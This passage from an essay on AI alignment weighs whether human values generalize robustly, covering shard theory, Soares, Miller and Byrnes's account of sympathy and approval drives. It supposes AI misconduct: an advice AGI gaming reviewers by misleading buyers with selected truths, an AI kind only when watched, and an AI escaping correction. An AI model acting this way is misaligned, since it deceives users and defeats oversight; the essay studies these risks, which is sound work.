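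Further selection brings smaller gains. Choosing the best person in a million takes 20 bits of selection and yields someone about 4.8 standard deviations above the median. The best in a billion takes 30 bits and is about 6.0 above, and the most caring person alive would take about 33 bits and be roughly 6.3 above. Pope's hope therefore has to depend on finding what made the remarkable people different and increasing it directly, rather than on searching through people.

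Pope reasons that if the causes of human care were already producing as much of it as they can, people would hardly differ in how much they care. They do differ, so there is room for improvement at least between the typical person and the best. But this doesn't establish how much room there is beyond the best. Men's heights, for example, have a standard deviation of about 7 centimeters, so the tallest man in a thousand is about 22 centimeters above average. That is good evidence that men can be taller than average, but very poor evidence that the same process of growth could produce a man five meters tall, because his skeleton would have to carry far more weight for its thickness.

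The arithmetic also leaves out conditions that nobody in the sample has faced. Let *ρ* be the correlation between how caring people are in ordinary life and how caring they would be in some new condition, and let *d* be how far the new condition lowers everyone's care on average, in standard deviations. If the spread between people stays the same, the expected level of the person chosen, measured from today's median, is

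3.1 × *ρ* − *d*.

With *ρ* = 0.9 and *d* = 0, she would be at 2.8, which is still exceptional. With *ρ* = 0.9 and *d* = 5, she would be at −2.2, worse than nearly everyone alive today, though still far more caring than most people in the same position. We can't estimate *ρ* or *d* from a thousand shopkeepers who have never owned every shop in a valley. Pope's argument is a good reason to think that care can increase under conditions like the present ones, but it has no bearing on *d*.

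### Soares on the details of kindness

Nate Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that an AI is unlikely to acquire anything like human kindness from its training. He first presents the opposing case, that a young mind growing up among others may have few ways to succeed, and that sincerely caring about those others may be a common one. In support, he notes that sociopaths haven't taken over the human population and that people are quite good at spotting those who only pretend to care.

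He answers that kindness survived because kind ancestors had more children, presumably by forming alliances more easily, and that other traits could also have helped creatures form alliances. Creatures could become trustworthy allies by keeping a record of honesty, or by having minds that others can read. Even creatures that do partly adopt each other's goals can differ in how far they adopt them, how long their patience lasts, what kinds of cheating they notice and how they deal with fakers. A very different mind would differ in these details, and people might not recognize the result as kindness. Power corrupts humans, and a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an AI in a way that nobody knew to guard against.

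Soares also appeals to the idea that people use their own brains to model other people's, an idea he and Yudkowsky repeat in the supplement to their book. If so, imagining someone else's pain can cause something like pain in the person imagining it, whereas an AI might have nothing that corresponds to pain.

A reviewer of most of the shard theory posts responded to these points in the replies to *Niceness is unnatural*. The reviewer agreed that trying to repeat evolution would fail, but said it was unnecessary because the details that mattered are already present in the design of human minds, where researchers can study them. If empathy needs shared machinery for modeling oneself and others, engineers would have to build that in. The reviewer also wasn't trying to reproduce the everyday niceness of 2022, and worried much more about getting an AI to care about others at all.

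Steven Byrnes, who studies the innate drives behind human social instincts, took a position between them. He thought that copying those drives exactly into an AI would almost certainly be a very bad plan, because they might work only in something with a human body that grows up at human speed in a human family. But he thought someone who understood the drives could adapt them. Another commenter suggested that "Niceness is contingent" would be a better title, because niceness appears often and reliably in nature.

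Soares's objection is strongest against the hope that an AI trained in roughly social surroundings will turn out kind. It barely weakens the claim that human learning reliably produces care in humans, because they all share most of the details he lists. The reply succeeds only if researchers find out which details matter, and Soares has good reason to doubt that they can guess. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that people have trouble predicting how alien motives will apply in a given case, so a small mistake could also be hard to notice.

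### Miller on heredity

In *The heritability of human values*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that shard theory treats people too much as blank slates who are born with a few crude rewards and learn everything else.

Miller's evidence comes mainly from studies of twins. A 2015 analysis combined 2,748 papers on 17,804 traits, with more than 14 million pairs of twins, and found an average heritability of 0.49. He cites work that puts the heritability of political values at about 40 percent, and other studies that find some genetic influence on prosocial behavior, vegetarianism and attitudes to dishonesty. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a particular population that is associated with genetic differences, so a figure of 40 percent doesn't mean that genes supply 40 percent of any one person's politics.

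Miller adds that heritability often rises with age. One study found this for prosocial behavior between ages two and seven. He thinks shard theory implies the opposite, because he reads it as saying that genes set up the reward system before birth and experience then takes over.

Pope replied that he had roughly guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in traits, including values. He saw no reason why reward circuits should be the same in everyone. Breeders could hardly have tamed foxes by selection if the foxes' reward circuits hadn't varied. A reward system also keeps working throughout a person's life, so its influence can grow. Byrnes gave the example of Alice, whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but who never hears any during her sheltered childhood. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, and eventually comes across those ideas.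 Her genes predict her political views better at forty than at ten, even though she learned all of those views.

Byrnes thought part of the disagreement was about the word "values", which Pope and Turner use where he would say "desires". He likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbor Dani and perhaps 5,000 other things, and he obviously doesn't have a gene for each. Some genes affect what he likes by affecting his sense of taste or beauty. So does experience, since a first kiss by the river would have made him like it a little more. Miller was not fully satisfied, because he thought calling something "learned" tends to stop people from asking what it evolved to do.

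The twin studies rule out a version of shard theory in which everyone starts with the same rewards and only experience makes people differ, but Pope and Turner say they never held that version. The studies do make the engineering harder. If about half of the difference between a remarkably caring person and an ordinary one is associated with their genes, their childhoods alone can't explain it, and an engineer who wants to reproduce that level of caring needs to know what the innate rewards are. The figures provide little evidence about robustness, because they describe differences between people within the range of lives those people have led.

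### Whether shards survive reflection

Wei Dai, who also worries about safety problems in humans themselves, had no major objection to shard theory as a model of human values. He was more worried about building an AI that works the same way. He thought such an AI would not be "reflectively stable", meaning that it might change its own values after thinking about them, and he had not seen shard theory's supporters explain how things would go well in the long run. The AI's equivalents of genes and upbringing would also be far outside the human range. And all people are at least partly selfish, a trait nobody wants to reproduce in an AI.

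The person Turner was arguing with expected that problems of reflective stability would be left to beings with more knowledge and intelligence than humans. That may happen, but it is a poor answer if those beings are the ones whose values might drift. Turner has a better answer. He thinks an AI doesn't need a perfect mixture of shards, because the stronger its good shards are, the more human welfare counts in its decisions. But this is reassuring only if the good shards stay strong when the AI starts to modify itself.

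One commenter feared that an AI might treat "keep humanity around" as a local rule that served some higher purpose, and find a way to serve that purpose better without any humans. The commenter gave examples of similar reasoning in people. A man walking through a forest at night hears rustling behind him, and a shard floods him with adrenaline. He later concludes that the reaction exists to keep him from being attacked, so he adopts safety as his goal. When he hears rustling in another forest, where he is sure there are no dangerous animals, he ignores it. Similarly, a person who grew up with a rule against shaking sleepers awake may decide that the rule was meant to make people happy, then move abroad and follow different manners with the same aim. And a person who decides that the rule against killing exists to promote human welfare may go on to kill a murderer.

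Someone replied that the general principle would still have to fit the cases the AI was trained on, where it had learned not to kill people. The commenter answered that this holds only while training continues to correct the AI. Once the AI can pursue its own conclusions, they no longer have to agree with the old cases.

Ignoring the rustling is an improvement, so overriding a shard isn't necessarily a mistake. It is a mistake if the overriding principle leaves out something the shard was doing. Suppose the shopkeeper decides her honesty was really a way of keeping customers content. She will then start to lie whenever a lie would please them more, and she will have a tidy explanation of why this is what she always valued.

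Soares makes a similar point about an AI that is nice only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. If the AI notices the inconsistency, it could extend its niceness to people it can't see, or it could discard niceness altogether. Humans face the same choice. In his example of a good outcome, someone enjoys sneering at outsiders but has a faint doubt about it, and after enough reflection they side with the doubt, though the pleasure was much stronger. He also mentions people who read some philosophy and commit to nihilism. In both cases, a small difference in how someone thinks through a conflict greatly changes how they live.

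The reviewer of the shard theory posts replied that an agent which already values altruism, and approves of valuing it, will avoid settling its conflicts in ways it can see would destroy that altruism. The reviewer conceded that the danger comes earlier, when the agent has learned to care somewhat but doesn't yet endorse caring. People also go through such a period, and some become less kind during it. Turner's list of open problems includes how a shard could become connected to an agent's view of itself well enough that other shards don't remove it.

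## The argument from the brain's reward system

Steven Byrnes thinks people's values become part of their self-image through an innate pleasure in being well thought of, which gradually turns honesty or kindness into a source of pride. His account overlaps with shard theory but puts more weight on innate reward, which he thinks keeps evaluating people's thoughts and correcting their desires throughout their lives.

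### Beliefs, desires and reward

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One part, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out more or less random and learns during life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify in detail, including the innate drives that make up the reward function.

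Two learning processes run in the first part, one that updates beliefs and one that updates desires. Someone who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala updates her beliefs but wants the same things as before. Someone who finds a new activity very pleasant will want to do it again, and someone who becomes depressed may stop enjoying an old activity and lose the desire for it.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes defines a desire as a learned concept, such as world peace or a nap, that was active just before a reward and now seems good in itself. A desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward. If a person does something she expected to like and finds it completely miserable and embarrassing, she may try it once more, but probably not ten more times.

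Mistaken desires therefore tend to correct themselves. Byrnes compares this to a chess program that has learned not to lose its queen but can still learn from more play when to sacrifice it. The exceptions he gives are that a mistaken desire may lead to something irreversible, or may keep a person away from the experience that would correct it. If the shopkeeper wrongly expects to dislike tourists, she will discover her mistake when the coach arrives, unless she has already sold the shop or locks the door whenever she sees a coach.

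Compassion is puzzling if the brain's reward system is always correcting people's desires. A friend's broken leg doesn't hurt anyone else, so people should learn to care only about their own injuries. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special mechanism because it follows from how brains learn to predict reward. Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* that someone else's pain and one's own are not very similar situations, and that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things. For example, tofu and feta look alike, but many people like only one of them.

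Byrnes begins his own solution with the example of spiders. Genes can build a crude detector for a spider in view, but not for a spider that someone merely knows is behind her. If the detector were the only source of her displeasure, she would learn to close her eyes to feel better. Byrnes therefore thinks the brain also learns which thoughts are associated with spiders, and that these thoughts can trigger the innate reaction on their own. People could then get real rewards just by thinking, as when someone realizes an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment.

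### Sympathy Reward

Byrnes proposes that concern for other people works similarly. Suppose a friend of the shopkeeper's comes in and winces at his bill.

1. Detectors in her brainstem respond to crude signs of a person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. ("Conspecific" means a member of the same species.)
2. For a fraction of a second, the flag turns her attention away from her own bodily feelings. Any feeling that her brain represents at that moment is therefore one she associates with her friend.
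3. Part of her brain has learned from her own life which thoughts go with pleasure or displeasure. It now responds to her friend's apparent displeasure. This gives the hypothalamus a signal it can use, though it has no concept of a bill.
4. If she regards him as a friend, his displeasure produces negative reward. If she regards him as an enemy, it produces positive reward. The more important the encounter feels to her, the stronger the reward.
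5. She finds a mistake in the bill, he looks relieved, and her own discomfort stops. After many such episodes, she wants him to be well even when he isn't there.

As a simplification, the reward is

*f* × *a* × *p*,

where *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, *a* is how important the encounter feels, and *p* is how pleased the other person seems. Suppose a neighbor and an employer both seem displeased, with *p* = −2, and both count as friends, with *f* = 1. If *a* is 1 for the neighbor and 3 for the employer, the rewards are −2 and −6. If the neighbor becomes an enemy, with *f* = −1, his displeasure produces a reward of +2.

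The brief reading of another person's feelings in the second and third steps differs from ordinary empathy. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes points out that this reading is involuntary and can lead to envy or schadenfreude as easily as concern.

Sympathy Reward is not the same as kindness, even toward friends. For example, it gives people some motive to slip a harmless antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against his wishes. Byrnes thinks people mostly don't want to do such things because a second reward opposes that motive.

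### Approval Reward and pride

According to Byrnes, Approval Reward comes from the same circuit. When someone looks the shopkeeper in the eye or calls her name, that person is thinking about her. The circuit also responds strongly at these moments, so the feelings it picks up are often feelings about her. She comes to want people to be pleased with her, as well as pleased in general.

He thinks this drive is innate partly because children want respect from a very young age, when it brings them no obvious benefit. He would also be happier to hear that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. This preference is good evidence that people don't simply calculate how useful admiration is, but weaker evidence that the desire is innate, because people could learn to value celebrities' admiration.

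In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes describes how approval could turn into lasting pride. The shopkeeper's friends admire honesty, and she enjoys their reaction when they see her correct a bill in a customer's favor. Later she gets a weaker version of the same reward by imagining their reaction. Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing.

Imagined approval then shapes how the shopkeeper sees herself. Thinking about oneself usually involves some idea of how one looks to others, so these thoughts feel better when they feature something admirable. Byrnes gives the example of someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers and laugh at readers, she will tend to regard walking as what she really wants and reading as a bad habit, and the reverse if they admire readers instead. A person's view of herself also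 affects what she uses willpower for and which desires she would change if she could. By this stage, the shopkeeper would choose to keep her honesty.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* distinguishes two ways a trait can become a source of pride. Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur because people he admires love wine, or because he loves it himself and comes to admire others who do. Byrnes calls the first route "person-first" and the second "desire-first". He trusts the second more as a source of honesty. Someone who seeks a particular person's approval will probably learn to seem honest before she learns to be honest, because that person reacts to how she seems. Someone who hates being confused and loves understanding things may come to take pride in getting them right and explaining them clearly.

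Kindness can also become a source of pride. People learn from experience that compassionate friends are good to have, so they admire compassion and enjoy seeing it in themselves. Byrnes uses this pride to explain why people often feel better after relieving someone's suffering than they did before noticing it, whereas sympathy alone would only return them to their earlier mood.

One reader objected that Approval Reward explains why people follow norms but not why they first began to punish others for breaking them. Punishing a liar wins approval only where people already take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty. Byrnes answered that people first get angry at anyone who makes their lives worse. Others then learn that anger usually means disapproval, so showing anger at a liar can win the approval of people who value honesty. He admitted that he hadn't worked out the mechanism that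 produces the initial anger.

If Byrnes is right, pride makes people's values more durable but does little to determine what those values are. The same process can make people proud of honesty, ruthlessness or baggy jeans. He notes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, so the values they take pride in depend heavily on whom they admire. The shopkeeper's honesty may survive a dishonest offer but still fade after several years among people who laugh at honest traders. This doesn't settle whether she would stay honest if nobody could ever catch her.

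### Neuroscience and conjecture

Part of this argument rests on well-studied biology. Animals have innate behaviors toward members of their own species, and researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that direct aggression, parenting and social contact. Hunger is a model for the friend-or-enemy setting. One group of hypothalamic neurons is active when an animal is hungry, a nearby group is active when it is full, and each group inhibits the other.

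The idea that the cortex learns nearly everything from scratch is more controversial. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes names the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a supporter but expects strong disagreement from most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think people are born with specialized mental modules. If they are right, genes might connect some social concepts to reward more directly than Byrnes allows.

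He gives several arguments for tracing even friendship and justice to innate reward. Besides the rodent research, he points out that a learning program whose reward is always zero never starts fighting for justice. He also appeals to Hume's view that nobody can derive what ought to be from facts alone, and says the cortex by itself could learn only facts. The program example shows that such a learner needs some reward, but not that people need a specifically social one.

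The circuit for sympathy and approval is conjecture. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes says he is sure of the innate detectors and the learned predictors that extend them, fairly confident about the brief readings of other people's feelings, and much less confident about the circuit. He told a reader that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet found the neurons for the friend-or-enemy setting.

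Experiments on rats are consistent with the theory but don't confirm it. Rats will choose the arm of a maze that helps another rat, and they will free a trapped rat if they are friendly with it. Byrnes concedes that his circuit isn't needed to explain either finding, because rats might find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

USC Dornsife describes an experiment in which people came to care more about someone after researchers linked that person's joy to rewards for the participants. The effect was subtle, but it continued when the rewards stopped. This supports the idea, which Byrnes and Millidge both accept, that reward can teach people whom to care about. The experiment is similarly limited, though, because it doesn't show whether people also have an innate circuit for sympathy. If desires fade once they stop predicting reward, it also needs explaining why the effect continued, though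 it might still have faded later.

The theory is hard to test because it can accommodate so many results. Since it attributes both compassion and the desire for approval to one circuit, people who want approval for its own sake might be expected to be especially compassionate too. Byrnes says they often aren't, because in some people the circuit responds mainly to direct attention, such as eye contact, while in others it also responds to people who are paying them no attention. This is possible, but it means the theory no longer clearly predicts that the two motives go together.

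A reader of *Social drives 1* proposed several experiments, including one on whether stage fright increases with the number of faces a speaker looks at. Byrnes replied that he could explain a positive correlation by saying that looking at faces causes fear, and a negative one by saying that frightened speakers avoid the audience's eyes. He acknowledged the danger of making up explanations afterwards and doubted that psychological experiments could settle much at this stage. A better test would trace the connections from the brain's face detectors and study the cell groups they lead to. Until someone does that, the theory plausibly explains familiar behavior in detail but has little evidence of its own.

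### What Byrnes claims about machines

Byrnes claims that human drives are worth studying because they sometimes produce good motives. He doesn't claim that a machine with the same drives would behave like a person, since it would lack a human body and childhood. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he also proposes leaving out drives that nobody needs in an AGI, such as those behind bloodlust and teenage angst. Even in people, the drives he would keep don't guarantee good motives. He thinks some people are helping to bring about a good future and others are making things worse, so he wants to know how drives of different strengths lead to different kinds of adults.

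The strength of Sympathy Reward relative to other drives also matters. With Sympathy Reward alone, a very powerful AGI might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. If Sympathy Reward were weak enough, it would have no effect. Byrnes infers that some strength in between would let sympathy matter without overriding everything else, though he doesn't know what it is. That seems right, but an AGI moderately influenced by sympathy could still have bad motives for other reasons.

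### How the moral circle forms

The detectors that trigger Sympathy Reward also help determine a person's moral circle, the beings whose welfare she cares about. Family members reliably trigger these detectors through their faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch, and bacteria never trigger them. People and cultures differ over the many cases in between; some people, for example, care about the feelings of flies.

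In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes lists five ways the detectors can miss someone who matters. An observer may not be paying attention to the person, or may pay attention without seeing them as a person, for instance by looking only at a deformity. She may see the person as an enemy or as unimportant, or wrongly believe that the person is fine.

People also have a motive to make these mistakes. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, so Sympathy Reward encourages people to relieve it, but also to look away or decide that the friend brought it on himself. Byrnes thinks it is harder to explain why anyone keeps paying attention. His answers include anxiety, love, and the pleasure of seeing oneself as compassionate.

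People also make the opposite mistake and feel sympathy for things that have no welfare. Byrnes's examples are teddy bears and, in his opinion, the chatbot LaMDA, which the engineer Blake Lemoine tried to help. He also speculates that before about 1300 to 800 BC, people in the Near East experienced realistic images as alive, which would explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed statues and took them to visit other statues. Calling these mistakes requires a standard for who deserves sympathy, which the circuit doesn't provide.

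The moral circle can also change while the detectors stay the same. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may begin to care about them after reading a blog post or finding that her friends have started to care. So the innate cues give people a starting point but don't fix the boundary. How far people's concern extends has to be measured because it can't be inferred from the mechanism.

### Culture and explicit reasoning

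One commenter thought Byrnes attributed too much to innate drives and too little to culture. For most of history, people who saw slaves suffer every day did not object to slavery, and today few people object to eating meat. The commenter argued that morality that extends to strangers and animals comes largely from culture and explicit reasoning. Some of it comes from arrangements that make cooperation benefit even selfish people, and some from arguments, such as those for utilitarianism, the view that everyone should try to maximize total welfare. Hardly anyone held that view before the eighteenth century. People who hear such arguments often enough eventually find them persuasive.

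Byrnes agreed that culture matters but said that people absorb it because of their drives, above all their wish to be like those they admire. Movements succeed by appealing to motives people already have, such as compassion, righteous indignation or spite, which is why nobody has founded one for an arbitrary goal like making sure that trees have an even number of leaves. He also thought that indifference to suffering needed less explanation than compassion, because we should expect indifference from any learner that has no reason to care. Arrangements that reward cooperation can explain why selfish agents cooperate, but they wouldn't make an AGI care about people if it didn't already.

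Byrnes's answer makes a good case that arguments need some innate motive to work on, but it doesn't explain why people extended their compassion when they did. Human drives can hardly have changed much between 1700 and 1900, but attitudes to slavery changed enormously, so most of that change must have come from culture, argument, economics and politics. Byrnes says that xenophobia also appeals to an innate motive, and he thinks the drives may not determine which motive wins in the end. An engineer who copied the drives but not the history might therefore get either compassion or xenophobia.

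### Why people seem to extend their values well

Byrnes offers an explanation for why people's values seem to carry over well to new cases. Suppose a person is deciding whether an unfamiliar way of life is an example of "human flourishing". The phrase largely means "good", and using it expresses approval, much as a cook says an ingredient "seasoned" a dish if she likes the result and "contaminated" it if she doesn't. To decide, the person imagines the new life from several angles and notices how she feels about it. She is consulting the same innate reactions that helped build her idea of flourishing.

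An AI with a fixed concept of human flourishing couldn't do this. It would have learned from familiar cases to associate flourishing with things like health, friendship and freedom, and a strange new case might fit some of those associations and not others. Without human-like reactions to consult, the AI might form a preference almost at random or dislike every option. It might also replace the old concept with new ones it didn't care about. Some commenters thought today's language models already apply human moral ideas to new cases quite well. Byrnes had already pointed out that the internet is full of stories about strange futures, so those cases aren't really new to the models. He replied to one commenter that today's models behave well mainly because they learn by imitating people, and that he expected later AI to learn differently.

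This explains why people always seem to succeed. A person will apply the word "flourishing" to whatever she approves of after consulting her reactions, so her concept can hardly fail by her own standards. A commenter gave the example of an ancient Egyptian, who would think modern people were terrible at worshipping the sun god Ra. The Egyptian might come to agree with modern people after enough thought, but they would of course expect that. Byrnes replied that he might have been thinking about this part of his argument wrongly.

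People may still agree with one another if they rely on similar reactions. One commenter gave a 70 percent chance that most people would reach quite similar moral views after very long reflection, because they share most of their innate rewards. The commenter was not more confident because the order in which people consider things could change their conclusions, and because innate rewards may differ among ordinary people as well as between psychopaths and everyone else. The 70 percent figure is only an estimate, but it is a claim that could be wrong, unlike the observation that people's concepts seem to carry over.

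### Two dilemmas

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two dilemmas, one about whether an AGI's desires should keep updating and the other about whether to lock in particular values. Both arise if the shopkeeper uses a brain-like AGI to advise customers on her website. A panel of reviewers marks each piece of advice as honest or dishonest, and the AGI's desires change to fit the marks.

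Suppose the updating never stops. The reviewers mark advice as honest if they can't find a false statement in it. Eventually the AGI discovers that it can encourage each buyer's existing mistaken ideas using only selected true statements. The reviewers don't notice, so the advice keeps getting good marks, and the AGI comes to want whatever earns those marks. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting, where the desires fit the reward so well that they exploit its flaws. He thinks something similar has happened to people, who now eat ice cream, play video games and take fentanyl because these things strongly trigger innate rewards.

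Under-sculpting would occur if the shopkeeper instead stopped the updating after three good years. By then, the AGI wants prices to be honest, and every price it has seen was both true and the same for everyone. Then the website starts charging each visitor a different price. The AGI keeps learning facts, so it understands exactly what has changed, but its desire for honest prices no longer has a clear meaning. Byrnes considers this change in concepts the major problem with under-sculpting. A minor problem is that the result depends on which desires the AGI happened to have when the updating stopped. The shopkeeper, faced with the new prices, could at least imagine a buyer finding out that his neighbor had paid half as much, and notice how she felt about it.

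The second dilemma appears if the AGI runs the shop for another thirty years. The shopkeeper could permanently lock in the rule that everyone pays the same price. If people later became convinced that poor families should pay less for heaters, the AGI would refuse to charge them less. The rule might also break down completely if technology changed what it meant to buy a heater. Without the lock, nobody could predict whether the AGI would learn to help poor families or decide, after a series of steps that each seemed reasonable, that every customer should pay as much as possible.

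People try to prevent some changes in their desires and welcome others. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become someone who wants cigarettes. But people are often glad that their desires have changed over the decades, and call it getting wiser.

Byrnes once thought that pausing some updates was an important part of why people are kind. He imagined a button that would hurt aliens too far away to ever affect him. He wouldn't want to press it, because the thought of their suffering would feel as bad as stubbing his toe. He explained this by proposing that the brain learns to recognize other people only when they are present, so nobody unlearns compassion while their friends are away. He now thinks the pause matters less than what the reward responds to, which is his belief about whether the aliens are happy. He also thinks that paused updates on their own lead to things like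 phobias. Someone with a phobia of spiders can meet thousands of harmless ones and stay afraid, because the fear keeps reinforcing itself.

Byrnes finds both sides of each dilemma hard to accept. For a while he went back and forth between plans, rejecting one because of one side and the next because of the other. He eventually decided that the dilemmas would exist even if nobody could build AGI, because they also apply to the future of human society. If he had to choose, he would mostly let desires keep updating and leave values open, as people do now. He hopes that an AGI with enough foresight would deliberately protect the values that matter most to it.

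In an earlier discussion, Byrnes pointed out that people already entrust the future to the next generation without knowing what it will want. Another participant was willing to do that only if the next generation couldn't do anything irreversible. Until now, each generation has been able to correct the mistakes of the one before, but advanced AI could quickly end that. Byrnes agreed that handing the future to a single AGI would be irreversible and that this was bad, but he doubted that anyone could prevent it and was looking for the least bad option. This irreversibility weakens the comparison with human society, where people have been able to leave their values open partly because mistakes could still be corrected later.

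## Compared with what, and how good is good enough

People can agree on everything someone does and still disagree about whether her values generalize well, because they compare her with different things. Suppose the shopkeeper once closed her shop for three days to nurse her spaniel after an operation. Most evenings she eats chicken or pork from factory farms, which keep their animals in crowded sheds, though she would be horrified if anyone kept her dog that way. Many people live like this, and whether their concern for animals generalizes well depends on the baseline.

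### Reproductive success

One baseline is what natural selection favored, which was passing on as many copies of one's genes as possible. By this measure, the shopkeeper's values failed when she nursed the spaniel, because those three days did nothing for her genes. Her taste for pork counts as a success, since a taste for meat helped her ancestors feed themselves and their children.

Yudkowsky and Soares use this baseline to argue that a mind's goals can end up far from what the process that shaped them selected for. In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book, they respond to the objection that humans still want what natural selection favored, since so many want children. They point out that sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors. If people wanted to spread their genes, they would compete for the chance to donate, as they now compete for promotions and places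 at Ivy League universities. Most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children, and birth rates are falling. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a safe treatment that replaces all of a person's DNA with other molecular machinery and prevents every illness, and they expect that many parents would be thrilled if their children got it. They conclude that people care about family but hardly at all about genes.

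Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument in *Thou Art Godshatter*, noting that nobody had an explicit concept of genetic fitness before the twentieth century. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares makes the same point with Oreos, which widened a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them into a large one. He and Yudkowsky fear the same for AI. If an AI cares about kindness only the way people care about genetic fitness, they expect it to invent something that is to kindness what contraception is to reproduction.

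Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI's abilities that alignment methods fail to keep up with.) In his view, an ancestral hunter and a modern shopkeeper are separate training runs of the same system. Each learned throughout her life from the rewards she encountered, so a difference in what they want doesn't show one trained system behaving differently in a new environment.

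Pope thinks the gap between fitness and human values is what we should expect, given how evolution works. By his rough estimate, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one slight change to the mix of genes. Evolution also doesn't correct people while they are learning to want the wrong thing. He says no sane developer would build an AI that way. He compares drawing lessons from evolution to carmakers studying a firm run by "insane space clowns", which used landmines as hubcaps. He thinks other carmakers would have nothing to learn from the fact that its cars exploded.

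Quintin Pope explained one development in human history and inferred that nobody should cite evolution about AI progress at all. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz called this conclusion "quite a leap" and thought the same standard would rule out most other analogies. Pope replied in the comments that he had meant the clowns to show that two situations can look alike and have completely different causes. That is true of the clowns, but the two sides disagree about whether it's true of evolution.

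Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out a narrower difference. Natural selection couldn't have aimed people's motives at genetic fitness, because people had no such concept. Language models learn concepts like honesty from human writing early in training, so developers can try to aim the models' motives at them.

Pope is right about training runs, and his point makes contraception a much weaker example of a person's values failing. But he says in a footnote that his own baseline, human learning, may not be very informative about AI, and claims only that it is much more informative than evolution.

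In an earlier discussion of the same comparison, someone objected that a person's reward circuits hardly change, whereas developers would have to find good ones for an AI through a search that looks a lot like evolution. The reply was that people born blind miss every innate reward that depends on sight and still end up with human values, so the details of the reward system can't matter very much. This is a good example, but blind people still have rewards from voices and touch, and they grow up among people who can see.

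The worry about new environments doesn't depend on natural selection, and Steven Byrnes has tried to rebuild it without evolution in a story about "Ev". Such a story needs only a designer who has a purpose, writes a reward function, and leaves the learner to explore. Suppose a designer wants people to protect animals. She can't build in a concept of animal welfare, so she makes people feel bad when an animal yelps or limps in front of them. This works as long as they keep their animals in the yard. Then they invent sheds, slaughterhouses and plastic trays. Every child born afterwards is a new training run and learns from rewards all her life, but she still grows up to buy cheap pork, because she never sees the pigs that would trigger the bad feeling.

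So fresh training in a new environment doesn't protect a value if the reward no longer responds to what the designer cared about. The designer could fix this by watching what people learn and rewriting the reward in time. Evolution can't do that, but Pope expects human developers to. His optimism depends on developers noticing the problem before the AI can stop them from correcting it.

### A goal picked at random

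A goal picked at random from everything a mind could want is a much easier standard, and by this measure the shopkeeper's concern for animals generalizes very well. Suppose she and a thoughtful vet answer 20 yes-or-no questions about how people should treat animals, such as whether people may drown kittens for fun, and they disagree only about cheap pork. A mind that answered by tossing a coin would match the vet at least that closely about once in 50,000 tries (a probability of 21/2²⁰).

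People who fear that an AI will want something meaningless often have a baseline like this in mind. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that love and friendship depended on features of human evolution that are missing from gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. Early humans had to cooperate and compete with each other to have children, while today's AIs imitate text and solve artificial problems. If so, human values may do much better than random ones for reasons that don't apply to an AI.

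No learner picks its goals at random. Neural networks are biased toward simple functions, so some goals are much more likely than others. In one debate about AI risk, a skeptic replied that this bias needn't help, because the simplest goal that fits the training may not be the one people would like. He also disliked the word "misgeneralization" because it suggests that there is a natural, correct way to generalize, which learners follow unless something goes wrong.

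His opponent thought that humans do generalize correctly, because people hardly ever spend 25 years seeming to care about those around them and then turn on them. The skeptic replied that hardly anyone gets the chance to gain enormous power through treachery, and that some of those who get the chance take it.

He also thought the argument was circular, because we work out what human values are by looking at what most people do. A vice then counts as an exception to human values if it is rare and as part of them if it is common. For example, if only one person in a thousand ate pork, others might say her concern for animals had failed. Since most people eat meat, hardly anyone says that about the shopkeeper.

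### What an observer could have foreseen

Yudkowsky and Soares's point about ice cream, paraphrased in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, concerns a different baseline, which is what an observer could have predicted. The skeptic's opponent imagined an anthropologist 100,000 years ago who somehow understood the innate reward system. He thought she would have correctly predicted empathy for one's own group, parental instinct and revenge.

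How well she would have predicted the shopkeeper depends on how detailed her forecast has to be. If Byrnes is right that sympathy depends on crude cues such as faces, voices and soft touch, she could have guessed that people would grow fond of tame animals and feel less for animals they never saw. She could easily have guessed that they would go on liking meat. But she could hardly have foreseen spaniels, vegetarians, or an industry that raises pigs out of its customers' sight.

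One person's values are easier to predict from her own life. In Pope's example, someone who grew up with dogs and was affectionate toward them probably doesn't want a future without dogs, or one in which dogs suffer. He once made a quick estimate of how much different kinds of evidence should count when we ask how a learner's goals relate to its training. He gave about 66 percent of the weight to the way people form values during their lives, 4 percent to evolution, and the rest to fields such as economics and machine learning. He reasoned that humans evolved only once, while billions of people have each learned their values in slightly different circumstances. He conceded that these billions cover only a small part of the possible ways of learning.

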